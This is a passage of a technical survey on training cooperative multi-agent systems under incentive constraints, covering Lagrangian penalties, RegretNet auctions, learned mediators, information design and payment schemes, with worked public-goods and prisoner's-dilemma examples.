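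Ivanov and colleagues accept that maximising welfare is a useful problem in its own right, so the dispute is partly about what to call cooperation. In practice, the importance of deviation gains depends on who can change an agent's policy after training. If separate owners can retrain or replace their agents and the designer has ignored these gains, the planned behaviour may not last.

In that case, the gains must also reflect the owners' interests, which may differ from the training rewards. Suppose the four players learn to contribute under reward exchange, with each keeping less than half of its own reward. Their gains are zero under the exchanged rewards, but an owner who cares only about its player's reward in the original game would still gain 0.5 by replacing that player with a free rider.

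### Putting a price on deviation gains

Most training algorithms maximise a single score and can't handle constraints directly. *Lagrange multipliers* turn the constraints into penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = W(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \left( \Delta_i(\pi) - \varepsilon \right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i \geq 0$ is the price of each unit by which agent $i$'s gain exceeds the tolerance. Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so the algorithm adjusts them during training:

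1. Estimate each agent's best response to the current policies, and from it the agent's gain.
2. Update the policies, or the rules if the designer can change them, to increase $\mathcal{L}$.
3. Raise $\lambda_i$ if agent $i$'s gain is above ε. If the gain is below ε, lower $\lambda_i$, but never below zero.
4. Repeat.

A weak search in the first step does more damage here than in a one-off measurement, because training favours policies whose profitable deviations the search misses.

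The public goods game shows what the penalty can and can't do. If all four players contribute with probability $p$, the tolerance is zero and every multiplier equals λ, the score is

$$W - \lambda \sum_i \Delta_i = 4 + 4p - \lambda(4 \times 0.5p) = 4 + p(4 - 2\lambda)$$

The score is highest at full contribution when λ is below 2 and at zero contribution when λ is above 2. In this game, a heavier penalty therefore removes the gains by removing the contributions, without making cooperation more stable. With a fine of 0.5, the gains are zero at every $p$, and the score is highest at full contribution for any λ.

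A positive tolerance creates a different problem. With ε = 0.1, the best policy is to contribute 20% of the time, but no fixed multiplier makes it the only optimum. At λ = 2 every contribution probability gives the same score, and at any other value the best probability is 0 or 1. If the algorithm fully optimises the policies at each step, they switch between always and never contributing. When everyone contributes, each gain is 0.4 above the tolerance, so λ rises. When nobody contributes, each gain is 0.1 below it, so λ falls a quarter as fast. The players therefore contribute in a fifth of the training steps, which gives the 20% average that the designer wanted, but a policy saved at any one step either always or never contributes.

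The *augmented Lagrangian* method reduces such jumps by adding a penalty on the square of the total gain. With a tolerance of zero and a weight of 1 on the extra term, the score becomes

$$4 + 4p - 2\lambda p - \tfrac{1}{2}(2p)^2$$

which is highest at $p = 1 - \lambda/2$. After each round, the algorithm increases λ by one player's gain.

| Round | λ | Probability of contributing | Each player's gain | Welfare |
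|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4.3 |

The probability of contributing falls by a quarter each round and approaches zero. If training stopped after ten rounds, welfare would be 4.3, higher than the 4 that the exact constraint allows. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from the small deviation gains that remain.

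### Training an auction to discourage lies

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng et al., 2017) uses the augmented Lagrangian method to design auctions. Economists have known the revenue-maximising auction for a single item since 1981, but there is still no complete solution for even two bidders and two items. Its system, RegretNet, uses one neural network to allocate the items and another to set the payments. The designer chooses the rules and assumes that bidders are honest. RegretNet maximises the seller's revenue instead of social welfare, subject to the constraint that no bidder can profit from lying.

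For each sampled set of valuations, RegretNet searches for the false bid that would help a bidder most, given what the others bid, and then averages the resulting gains over the samples. The best false bid can differ for each set of rival bids, so this measure credits a lying bidder with more information than a real bidder would have. Reducing the average gain to zero is therefore a strict requirement, and meeting it makes honest bidding best whatever the rivals do.

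During training, the algorithm made 25 small adjustments to improve the false bids before each network update, and it raised the multipliers once every 100 updates. The final test used a much more thorough search, which started from 1,000 random false bids and adjusted each one 2,000 times.

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on five auctions with one bidder, two items and a known optimal solution. Revenue came within about 1% of the optimum in all five, and the average gain from lying was below 0.001. In two of them, RegretNet earned slightly more than the theoretical maximum, for example 0.554 instead of 0.550. That maximum applies only to auctions that fully remove the incentive to lie, and the surplus came from the small gains from lying that remained, as in the tenth round of the public goods example.

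"Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning" compares RegretNet with linear programming, an exact method that requires a short list of possible valuations. With two bidders and three items, the linear program took 69 hours with only five values allowed per item, while RegretNet took about nine hours. The linear program's reported revenue was higher, 1.53 against 1.291, but because valuations were rounded to those five values, it charged some bidders more than the items were worth to them. It also left an average gain from lying of 0.019.

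RegretNet is not guaranteed to find the best auction, because its optimisation problem is non-convex and training can stop at a solution that is only locally best. According to *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), the trade-off between revenue and regret also depends on training settings such as the starting multipliers, the weight on the squared term and the rate at which that weight grows. A revenue figure for such an auction therefore means little without a figure for how much bidders can still gain by misreporting.

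### A game between a coordinator and a deviator

*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) avoids non-convexity by optimising the policy of a single central coordinator. The coordinator might recommend actions to the players, or collect their bids and decide who wins. The paper calls it a mediator, although players don't have to hand over their decisions to it. Each player's intended policy is fixed in advance, either to follow the recommendations or to bid honestly. The objective and the profit from any particular deviation are then both linear in the coordinator's choices, once these are written in a suitable form.

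This makes it possible to treat the whole problem as a two-player zero-sum game, for which researchers already have good algorithms:

1. A chance move decides whether a deviation is allowed and, if so, which player may deviate. The coordinator doesn't see the result.
2. Everyone plays the original game. If a deviation is allowed, an opponent called the deviator chooses that player's actions, while all the other players behave as intended.
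3. The payoffs are scaled so that the coordinator's expected payoff is its objective minus λ times the sum of the players' gains.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, above a critical multiplier, the solutions are exactly those of the constrained problem. In the public goods game, the critical value is 2. If a coordinator tells players to contribute with probability $p$, each player gains $0.5p$ by ignoring the advice, so the score is the same as before. The coordinator can't improve on universal free riding, because advice doesn't change what a contribution costs.

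The critical multiplier can be large in other games, which widens the range of rewards. Deep reinforcement learning usually isn't precise enough to handle such a wide range, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a version without a large multiplier. It picks a target for the objective and tests whether the coordinator can reach it without giving anyone a profitable deviation. It then raises the target if the coordinator can and lowers it if not.

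In the public goods game, the first target might be a welfare of 6, halfway between 4 and 8. To reach it, players would have to contribute at least half the time, and each would then gain at least 0.25 by deviating, so the target is impossible. The next target is 5, and later targets approach 4. Each halving of the remaining range requires solving another game, but the rewards stay within fixed limits.

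In tests on 23 benchmark games with several kinds of equilibrium, the single-game version was usually faster than linear programming, often by a factor of more than ten. In a version of Battleship with 1.4 million positions, for example, it found one kind of equilibrium in 2.7 seconds, compared with 38 for linear programming. Its times are somewhat flattering because they come from the fastest of several settings tried for each game.

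They also designed a two-round auction for two bidders with limited budgets. It earned more than every second-price auction in the comparison, and honest bidding was optimal to within a small numerical error. It gave an item away for free 8% of the time, which may encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier.

Zhang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning with the target-based version for a four-round auction, which was too large for exact methods. Revenue was about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. The version with a large multiplier didn't work with deep learning. They caution that the learned deviators may have missed some profitable deviations, although the same method had reproduced the exact results for the smaller auction.

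### Checking candidates in order of welfare

An algorithm can also ignore incentives at first and check them later. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) train agents to cooperate in many different ways and rank the resulting joint policies by welfare. They then test the policies from the highest welfare down and stop at the first one they can turn into an ε-equilibrium.

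The test allows the other agents to punish a deviator. For each agent, the algorithm solves a zero-sum game in which that agent tries to maximise its payoff after deviating and all the others work together to minimise it. If no agent can gain more than ε by deviating under these punishments, the algorithm adds them to the candidate and returns the result.

In the infinitely repeated public goods game, the worst punishment the other three players can impose is grim trigger. Under this punishment, the gain from deviating is zero when the discount factor is 0.9, so full contribution passes the test. When the discount factor is 0.2, the gain is 0.25, and full contribution fails at any tolerance below that.

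Jothimurugan and colleagues describe each agent's goal with a logical rule instead of a reward function. In one of their examples, four cars approach an intersection, and each must cross before or after certain others. Not all the goals are compatible. Three cars could succeed if the black car stayed where it was, but the black car can do better by moving into a gap in the traffic, and the others can't stop it. Because of this incentive to deviate, the algorithm rejects the three-car plan and settles on one in which two cars succeed.

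The researchers compared their method with two others on five sets of goals. The first estimates how the environment works and then computes an equilibrium, choosing the best one available at each step. The second trains each car separately on its own goal. Welfare here means the average probability that a car achieves its goal.

| Cars | Search and verify: welfare (largest gain) | Equilibrium of an estimated model | Separate learners |
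|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 (0.00) | 0.32 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.51) |
| 4 | 0.55 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.20) |
| 4 | 0.49 (0.00) | 0.45 (0.00) | 0.11 (0.22) |
| 3 | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00), in 4 of 10 runs | 0.23 (0.39) |
| 5 | 0.58 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.01), in 7 of 10 runs | No run finished in 24 hours |

The separate learners did badly on both measures. The model-based method found equilibria in the runs that finished, but in two cases the equilibria had very low welfare, so small deviation gains again did not indicate a good outcome.

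The new method guarantees, with high probability, that any joint policy it returns is an ε-equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee the highest welfare, because the best policy may not be among the candidates. With the first set of goals for four cars, three cars could have succeeded in equilibrium if the blue car had waited in the intersection for the two behind it. No candidate included this manoeuvre, so the algorithm found a solution in which only two cars succeeded. The number of candidates can also grow exponentially with the number of agents.

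### Why training can miss the best equilibrium

When agents choose their policies independently, the joint policies that satisfy the constraints may be isolated points. The stag hunt described earlier has three equilibria: both agents hunt the stag (welfare 8), both hunt hares (welfare 2), or each hunts the stag half the time (welfare 4).

The gains are positive between these points. If both hunters choose the stag with the same probability $q$, each hunter's gain is $q(1-2q)$ when $q$ is below one half and $(1-q)(2q-1)$ when it is above. An algorithm that does nothing but reduce these gains will move from $q = 0.2$ to zero, where both hunt hares. If it starts between 0.25 and 0.75, it will end at one half. It reaches the best equilibrium only if it starts above 0.75. In the one-round public goods game, the same algorithm ends with everyone free riding, wherever it starts.

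*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) presents an algorithm of this type for games with several players and hidden information. At each step, the algorithm computes every player's best response, changes all the policies slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of the deviation gains, and moves any invalid result to the nearest valid policy.

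Ganzfried tested the method on a five-card, three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very simple card game. Reducing the sum of the players' deviation gains brought the largest gain down to 0.0016, while reducing the largest gain directly lowered it only to 0.0236. He attributes the difference to smoothness, since the largest gain depends on one player at a time and can change direction abruptly.

With six cards, two older algorithms did better than the new method. The best results came from running one of them, fictitious play, for 1,000 rounds and then switching to the new method, which brought the largest gain well below 0.0001. The new method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it ignores welfare. Ignoring welfare doesn't matter in poker, where the players' winnings always add up to zero, but it would matter in a social dilemma.

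*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) similarly limits each agent's *swap regret*, or how much the agent could gain by consistently replacing one action with another. Many joint policies may have low swap regret, so the algorithm uses Lagrange multipliers to search for one with high welfare while keeping each agent's regret near a chosen limit.

A coordinator makes only some versions of the problem easier. According to Zhang and colleagues, finding the best equilibrium in a sequential game takes polynomial time for two types of equilibrium in which players can communicate with the coordinator. For three types of correlated equilibrium, in which the coordinator effectively has to forget some of what has happened, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

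### Choosing the tolerance

Tolerating a small gain from deviation can greatly increase welfare. Liu and colleagues report that in a prisoner's dilemma, raising the largest allowed gain from 0 to 0.1 increased the welfare their algorithm achieved from 0.4 to 1.0. In the public goods game, the same change increased welfare only from 4 to 4.8. How much tolerance is safe depends on what retraining an agent would cost its owner, who has no reason to do it if the cost exceeds what the agent could gain.

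*Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) applies the constrained problem to software that bids for advertising space. The experiments measure the maximum gain relative to social welfare and the share of training runs that satisfy the constraint to within 5%. Lowering the method's penalty setting increased both welfare and the maximum gain. Over a middle range of settings, the method achieved higher welfare and a lower maximum gain than all its competitors, including an algorithm by Jothimurugan and colleagues. But the reported share of successful runs was only "above 65%", so nearly 35% may have failed to satisfy the constraint to within 5%. An operator would therefore need to check that the policies it planned to use satisfied the constraint.

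When several designers set rules at the same time, they may have to tolerate some incentive to lie. Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, studies organisations that each design incentives for their own members while competing with one another. A tiny change in one organisation's rules can give another's members a reason to lie. In an example from 1982, the designers therefore have no equilibrium if members' incentives to lie must be exactly zero. Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if each organisation's members may expect to gain up to ε by lying, for any ε above zero.

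## Mediators trained under incentive constraints

A *mediator* discourages free riding by changing how the other agents respond when one refuses to cooperate, whereas a fine changes the payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator as a reliable party that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and that follows a plan announced beforehand. It can't force agents to accept, and those who decline play for themselves.

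Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, it gets 7 and the other gets −5, so a player gains 5 by defecting from mutual cooperation. They then let each player *commit*, which means handing its decision to a mediator. The mediator cooperates for both players if both commit, and defects for a player that commits alone. The table shows one player's payoffs.

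| | Other player defects | Other player cooperates | Other player commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| **Commit** | 0 | 7 | 2 |

If both players commit, each gets 2. A player that switches to defecting gets 0, because the mediator then defects too, and a player that switches to cooperating on its own gets −5. The deviation gain has fallen from 5 to 0 without any payment.

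Committing is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does, so the mediator adds a good equilibrium in which both players commit. But when the other player defects, committing only ties with defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The same kind of threat works in any one-step game with an outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues prove in *CoopEval* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models. If everybody commits, the mediator plays the strategies that produce the preferred outcome. If one player refuses, the mediator plays the equilibrium strategies for the others, so the refuser can't get more than its equilibrium payoff.

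### Incomplete coalitions

In the public goods game, a mediator could contribute for all four players if all of them commit and otherwise contribute nothing. If the others commit, a player gets 2 by committing and 1 by refusing and keeping their unit, so the deviation gain is zero.

This rule is hard to learn from experience. If the other players each commit half the time, committing makes a difference in only one game in eight with three other players, and one in 512 with nine. Agents could discover the benefit more easily if the mediator also cooperated for a *coalition* (the agents that have committed) that doesn't include everyone, but that can bring free riding back.

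If three of the four players commit and the fourth keeps its unit, the result depends on how often the mediator contributes for the three.

| How often the mediator contributes for three members | Each member gets | The outsider gets | Gain from leaving a full coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds of the time | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A mediator that maximizes only its members' payoffs will always contribute, because they then get 1.5 instead of 1. The outsider gets 2.5, so the gain from deviating is as large as it was without a mediator. The highest contribution rate that removes this gain is two thirds, which lowers each member's payoff by about 0.17.

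### How the training works

Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator and the agents together. Each has an *actor*, a neural network that chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future returns. Every agent has its own networks and learns only from its own rewards. The researchers avoided sharing networks between agents because this could make them cooperate without any individual reason to.

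The mediator's actor receives the list of committed agents as input, so it can learn a different policy for each coalition. It chooses each member's action separately, using that member's observation. The mediator's critic estimates the return of every agent, committed or not. The critic needs all the agents' observations and rewards, but only during training.

One round of training has four steps:

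1. Each agent chooses an action of its own or commits.
2. The mediator sees who has committed and acts for them.
3. The agents and the mediator update their actors and critics from the resulting rewards.
4. The mediator adjusts the prices on its incentive constraints.

A *naive* mediator maximises the coalition's total return and skips the last step. A *constrained* mediator must also satisfy two conditions. Let $V_i(C)$ be agent $i$'s expected return when the coalition is $C$:

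$$\text{members: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C \setminus \{i\})\right] \qquad\qquad \text{outsiders: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C \cup \{i\})\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C)\right]$$

The *incentive-compatibility constraint*, on the left, requires that a member do at least as well inside the coalition as it would outside. The *encouragement constraint*, on the right, requires that an outsider do no better than it would by joining. Both apply to averages over the coalitions that the agents form, because an agent chooses before it knows who else will commit. The mediator can always satisfy both by copying what the agents would have done alone, but this is no better than having no mediator.

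With Lagrange multipliers, the constraints become weights on the agents' rewards. When the mediator chooses an action for member $i$, it maximises the long-run value of

$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \mu_j r_j$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ gives extra importance to member $i$'s own reward, and $\mu_j$ makes outsider $j$'s reward count against the action. In the public goods game, a high $\mu_j$ leads the mediator to contribute less often while agent $j$ stays out. The mediator updates $\lambda_i$ by comparing the critic's two estimates for that member:

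$$\log \lambda_i \leftarrow \log \lambda_i - \alpha\left[V_i(C) - V_i(C \setminus \{i\})\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The weight rises if the member would do better outside and falls if it does better inside. The weight on an outsider's reward follows the same rule, rising when the outsider does better than it would by joining. Using logarithms keeps the weights positive.

These constraints compare committing with what the agent currently does when it acts alone, while the deviation gain uses the best it could do. An agent that plays badly on its own can therefore satisfy them and still have a profitable deviation, so they don't quite limit the deviation gain.

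### Results in one-step games

Ivanov and colleagues ran each version of the prisoner's dilemma 50 times and each public goods game 10 times. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a naive mediator, they committed about 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both committed. Constraints weren't necessary, because a player who stays out of a two-player coalition has no cooperating partner to exploit.

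Their public goods games had 3, 10 or 25 players. The multiplier was 2 in the smaller games and 5 in the largest. The rewards below run from 0 to 1.

| Players | Mediator | Agents commit | Mediator contributes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | – | – | 0.01 |
| 3 | Naive | 66% | 99% | 0.65 |
| 3 | Constrained | 92% | 96% | 0.89 |
| 10 | None | – | – | 0.00 |
| 10 | Naive | 16% | 0% | 0.01 |
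| 10 | Constrained | 96% | 86% | 0.83 |
| 25 | None | – | – | 0.00 |
| 25 | Naive | 12% | 2% | 0.01 |
| 25 | Constrained | 93% | 82% | 0.82 |

With three players and a naive mediator, two committed and the third exploited them. If all three contribute, each gains 1 unit. If only two do, they gain 1/3 of a unit each and the free rider gains 4/3. In theory, the mediator should contribute 75% of the time for a coalition of two, which leaves the third player indifferent about joining. The constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time.

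These learned policies are simple enough that the gain from leaving a full coalition can be calculated. It was about 0.33 with the naive mediator, the same as in the original game, and about 0.04 with the constrained one. The constraints therefore removed most, but not all, of the incentive to leave.

The naive mediator failed more completely with ten players. A coalition in that game needs at least six members before they benefit from contributing, and agents that commit 16% of the time will rarely form one that large. The constrained mediator had to handle incomplete coalitions even after training. If 25 agents each commit independently 93% of the time, all of them commit in fewer than one game in five.

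The incentive-compatibility constraint matters most when the players aren't interchangeable. Ivanov and colleagues tested it in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The second player can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and the second 0. A naive mediator chooses the sacrifice because the total payoff is 5, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation, and the second player learned to commit only 0.2% of the time.

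The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%. Both players committed at least 98% of the time, and welfare was about 4.35. The best a mediator can do is 4.5, from an equal mix that gives the first player 3.5 on average and the second player 1, which is what the second player gets under mutual defection. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because no member does worse than it would alone, but this still allows nearly all the benefit of cooperation to go to one player.

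Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009) explains why this loss doesn't arise in the public goods game. According to Ivanov and colleagues, it proves that every symmetric game has a mediator that can reach maximum welfare with everybody willing to commit. They use the term *mediated equilibrium* for a plan that makes unanimous commitment an equilibrium. In the game with the sacrifice, which isn't symmetric, the best mediated equilibrium has a welfare of 4.5 instead of 5.

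### The commitment window

In a game with many steps, the designer also has to decide how many steps a commitment lasts. Ivanov and colleagues call this number the *commitment window*, $k$. With $k = 1$, agents can leave at every step, so staying committed has to be worthwhile for them at each step. With a longer window, it only has to be worthwhile over the whole window.

Ivanov and colleagues show the difference with a two-step prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the first agent a payoff of −1 and the second agent 4 in the first step, then gives each agent 2 in the second step. Mutual defection gives both agents 0 in either step. The first agent committed in the first step only about 1% of the time with $k = 1$, while both agents committed over 99% of the time with $k = 2$.

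The longer window raises welfare from 4 to 7, ignoring a slight discount. But the first agent's total falls from 2 to 1, because it can no longer skip the first step and join for the second. It still accepts because it would get nothing if it refused altogether. A longer commitment window can therefore raise total welfare but leave some of the agents who agree to it worse off than a shorter one would.

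The largest test was a public goods game with ten turns. Every agent started with 1 unit and could contribute half of its current holdings each turn. The multiplier was 2 with three agents and 5 with ten agents. Holdings carried over, so early contributions compounded.

| Agents | Mediator | Reward, $k = 1$ | Agents commit | Reward, $k = 10$ | Agents commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | – |
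| 3 | Naive | 0.15 | 67% | 0.96 | 99% |
| 3 | Constrained | 0.48 | 80% | 0.99 | Over 99% |
| 10 | None | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |
| 10 | Naive | 0.00 | 8% | 0.79 | 85% |
| 10 | Constrained | 0.73 | 90% | 0.79 | 91% |

The constraints helped greatly when agents could leave at every turn, but made little difference to the reward when a commitment lasted the whole game. In the three-agent game, an agent ends with 57.7 units if all three contribute in every turn, but with only 15.7 if it keeps everything while the other two contribute throughout, because the pot then grows much more slowly. An agent that has to choose once between these two options will therefore commit even to a naive mediator.

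These numbers also cast doubt on Ivanov and colleagues' argument that any behaviour that emerges is an equilibrium by design, since agents pursue their own rewards and are free to leave. With $k = 1$ and a naive mediator, one of the three agents exploited the other two, but it was probably far from its best response. If the other two contribute whatever happens, the best plan is to contribute for nine turns and free ride only in the last, which returns 64.1.

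The same plan would succeed against a naive mediator with $k = 10$. An agent could stay out of the coalition, contribute on its own for nine turns and keep its holdings in the tenth. It would gain 6.4 more than by committing, even though almost all the trained agents committed. A high rate of commitment therefore doesn't establish that the deviation gain is zero. Testing that would require a separate search for a best response.

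### Where mediators can fail

The number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents can form 15, ten can form 1,023, and 25 can form more than 33 million. In the one-step public goods games, Ivanov and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the mediator only the number of agents that had committed. This is enough only when the agents are interchangeable. A neural network can generalise between similar coalitions, but may do so badly.

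Both constraints also depend on the critic's estimates of what would have happened in a different coalition. Once nearly all agents commit, training includes few examples of coalitions with a member missing, which are the cases that determine whether an agent gains by leaving. An error in estimating those cases gives the constraint the wrong weight. Ivanov and colleagues also used one multiplier per agent instead of a separate one for each situation, which they suspect may explain the weaker result with three agents and $k = 1$.

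Agents also have to know the mediator's plan and believe that the mediator will keep to it. The threat in the public goods game works only if the mediator carries it out, even though its members would do better if it contributed for them after a refusal. Ivanov and colleagues rely on a central mediator that takes over the decisions of committed agents, so nobody can commit and then defect. They mention cryptography as a possible replacement.

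All their experiments used small games in which they already knew the best policy. They did not compare their method with other algorithms or test it in environments where cooperation itself is hard to learn, leaving both to later work. They also left out deviations by groups of agents.

### Advice instead of control

An adviser can recommend actions without taking control of anyone. Advice to contribute doesn't change the half unit that a player gains by free riding, so the adviser needs to offer something else, usually information. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender that sees more of the environment than the receiver and tries to influence the receiver's actions.

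Advice has to satisfy an *obedience constraint*: a receiver that hears a recommendation must not expect to do better by taking another action. If $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the sender recommends action $a$ in that state, and $r$ is the receiver's reward, then for every recommended action $a$ and alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) - r(s,a')\right] \geq 0$$

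This condition sets the receiver's gain from disobeying to zero. Lin and colleagues use a standard example in which a professor writes recommendation letters for students and a company decides whom to hire. One third of the students are strong. The company gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gets 1 for every hire.

| Professor's letters | Professor gets | Company gets | Total |
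|---|---|---|---|
| No information, so the company hires nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recommend all strong students and 40% of weak ones | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Recommend everybody, if the company obeys | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the company could gain 0.33 by ignoring the letters, so the advice violates the incentive constraint. The professor can recommend up to half of the weak students before the company would do better by ignoring the letters. At that limit, nearly all of the benefit goes to the professor. As with the mediator, the constraint only ensures that the receiver does no worse than it would by ignoring the advice.

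Learning such advice is difficult because a sender's early messages are mostly random. The receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to make them informative. Neither can improve alone, so both deviation gains are zero even though communication would help both.

To deal with this, Lin and colleagues introduced a *signaling gradient*, which updates the sender according to how its message changes the receiver's action. Ordinary policy-gradient training leaves out this effect. They also let the sender use general messages instead of recommending exact actions. Their *extended obedience constraint* compares the receiver's expected return from its usual response to a message with its expected return from responding as if it had received a different one. They prove that this constraint leads to the same optimum as the original.

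The extended constraint can't rule out uninformative messages by itself. If the receiver responds to every message in the same way, both sides of the comparison are equal and the constraint holds automatically.

They trained each method with at least 15 random seeds. In the hiring game, both methods without obedience constraints ended with uninformative letters and no benefit for anyone, while both methods with the constraints reached the best outcome for the professor. This held with or without the signaling gradient. An earlier method called DIAL, which trains the sender to help the receiver, produced honest letters.

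The signaling gradient mattered more in a game with several steps. The receiver moved around a small grid looking for a green apple, while the sender could see both apples and wanted the receiver to reach the red one. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

A receiver that thinks ahead can also have reason to disobey. The company might refuse to hire anyone for a while, even when each letter is worth following, to force the professor to be more honest later. Obedience constraints that consider only a single decision can miss this, just as one-step deviation gains miss later consequences. To discourage such refusals, Lin and colleagues suggest also requiring the receiver's total benefit from responding to the messages to exceed a small margin, which gives it more reason to trust the sender. In the hiring example, larger margins and heavier penalties for breaking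 the constraints made the professor more honest, up to a point. Lin and colleagues tested only one sender and one receiver.

### Recommending whole policies

*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) extends advice to several agents with private information. Each agent reports its preferences once, the system recommends a complete policy to everyone, and the agents then play without further help. The researchers compare this to a navigation app that asks drivers where they are going.

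Such a system has to account for lying and disobedience together, because an agent might gain from combining them even if neither helps alone. For example, a driver could name a false destination so that the app moves other cars out of the way, then ignore the recommended route. Guresti and colleagues therefore limit the gain from the best combination of a false report and a different policy. A separate participation constraint limits what an agent could gain by reporting nothing and responding as well as it can to the others' recommended policies.

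Reinforcement learning searches for these deviations in inner problems and improves the recommendations in an outer one. This search is closer to the deviation gain than Ivanov and colleagues' constraints, which use whatever the agent currently does alone. Guresti and colleagues also search for the best deviation separately for each combination of private preferences. Like RegretNet's test for false bids, this assumes a deviator has information it wouldn't normally have.

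The mediators use no payments, and agents may still have some incentive to deviate. In tests that included lane changing and traffic congestion, the reported welfare was close to that of methods that ignore incentives, and agents had much weaker incentives to deviate. The recommended policies depend only on the current state, so they can't punish an earlier defection unless the state records it.

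*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studies mediators that act for agents, but estimates each agent's return separately instead of estimating a single total. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues applied mediators to language-model agents. They compared four kinds of mechanism and found that contracts, which let players agree on payments, and mediators were the most effective.

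## Payments and contracts that remove the gain

The fine of 0.5 on free riders described earlier reduces every player's deviation gain at full contribution to zero without a mediator. Any other transfer that favours contributors over free riders by 0.5 has the same effect, but transfers differ in what they cost and who must agree to them.

### Subsidies and fines

A designer could pay each contributor a subsidy of 0.5, or fine each free rider 0.5 and divide the money equally among the other three players. If each player contributes with probability $p$, the designer pays an average of $2p$ per round in subsidies or collects an average of $2(1-p)$ in fines.

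| Probability of contributing | Subsidies paid per round | Fines collected per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

When every player contributes fully, the subsidy costs 2 units per round, while nobody owes a fine. Sharing out the fines doesn't weaken the incentive to contribute, because no player gets back any of its own fine.

The effect of a transfer depends more on who funds it than on whether the designer calls it a subsidy or a fine. Suppose the other three players fund each contributor's subsidy equally. If three players contribute, each receives 0.5 and pays 1/6 towards each of the other two subsidies, which leaves 1/6. The free rider pays 1/6 three times, or 0.5. The fine produces the same transfers, and they cancel when everybody contributes. If all four players share the cost equally, each contributor pays a quarter of its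 own subsidy, so the subsidy has to rise to 2/3 to be worth 0.5 to the contributor.

### What a promise costs

In *K-Implementation*, which first appeared in 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) worked out the cheapest promise an outsider can make to get players to act as it wants. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid actions or take money from anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what all the players do, and the cost is the amount it must pay if they behave as intended.

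Their theorem covers finite games in which every player has at least two strategies. The outsider must be able to see the players' actions, and the players must believe its promises. The only assumption about rationality is that players avoid *dominated* strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Let $z$ be the intended profile, with one strategy for each player, and let $\Delta_i(z)$ be player $i$'s deviation gain there. The lowest cost of leaving $z$ as the only undominated choice is

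$$k(z) = \sum_i \Delta_i(z)$$

which is NashConv at $z$. The outsider can't pay less, because each player's payment has to cover what that player could gain by deviating while the others comply. It doesn't need to pay more either. It may have to promise extra money for cases in which other players deviate, but nobody collects that money when everyone complies.

In the public goods game, the outsider could promise each contributor 0.5 if all four contribute and 0.6 if anyone doesn't. Contributing then earns as much as keeping the unit when the other three contribute, and 0.1 more otherwise, so keeping the unit is a dominated strategy. When all four contribute, the outsider pays 2 units in total, which equals NashConv at that outcome.

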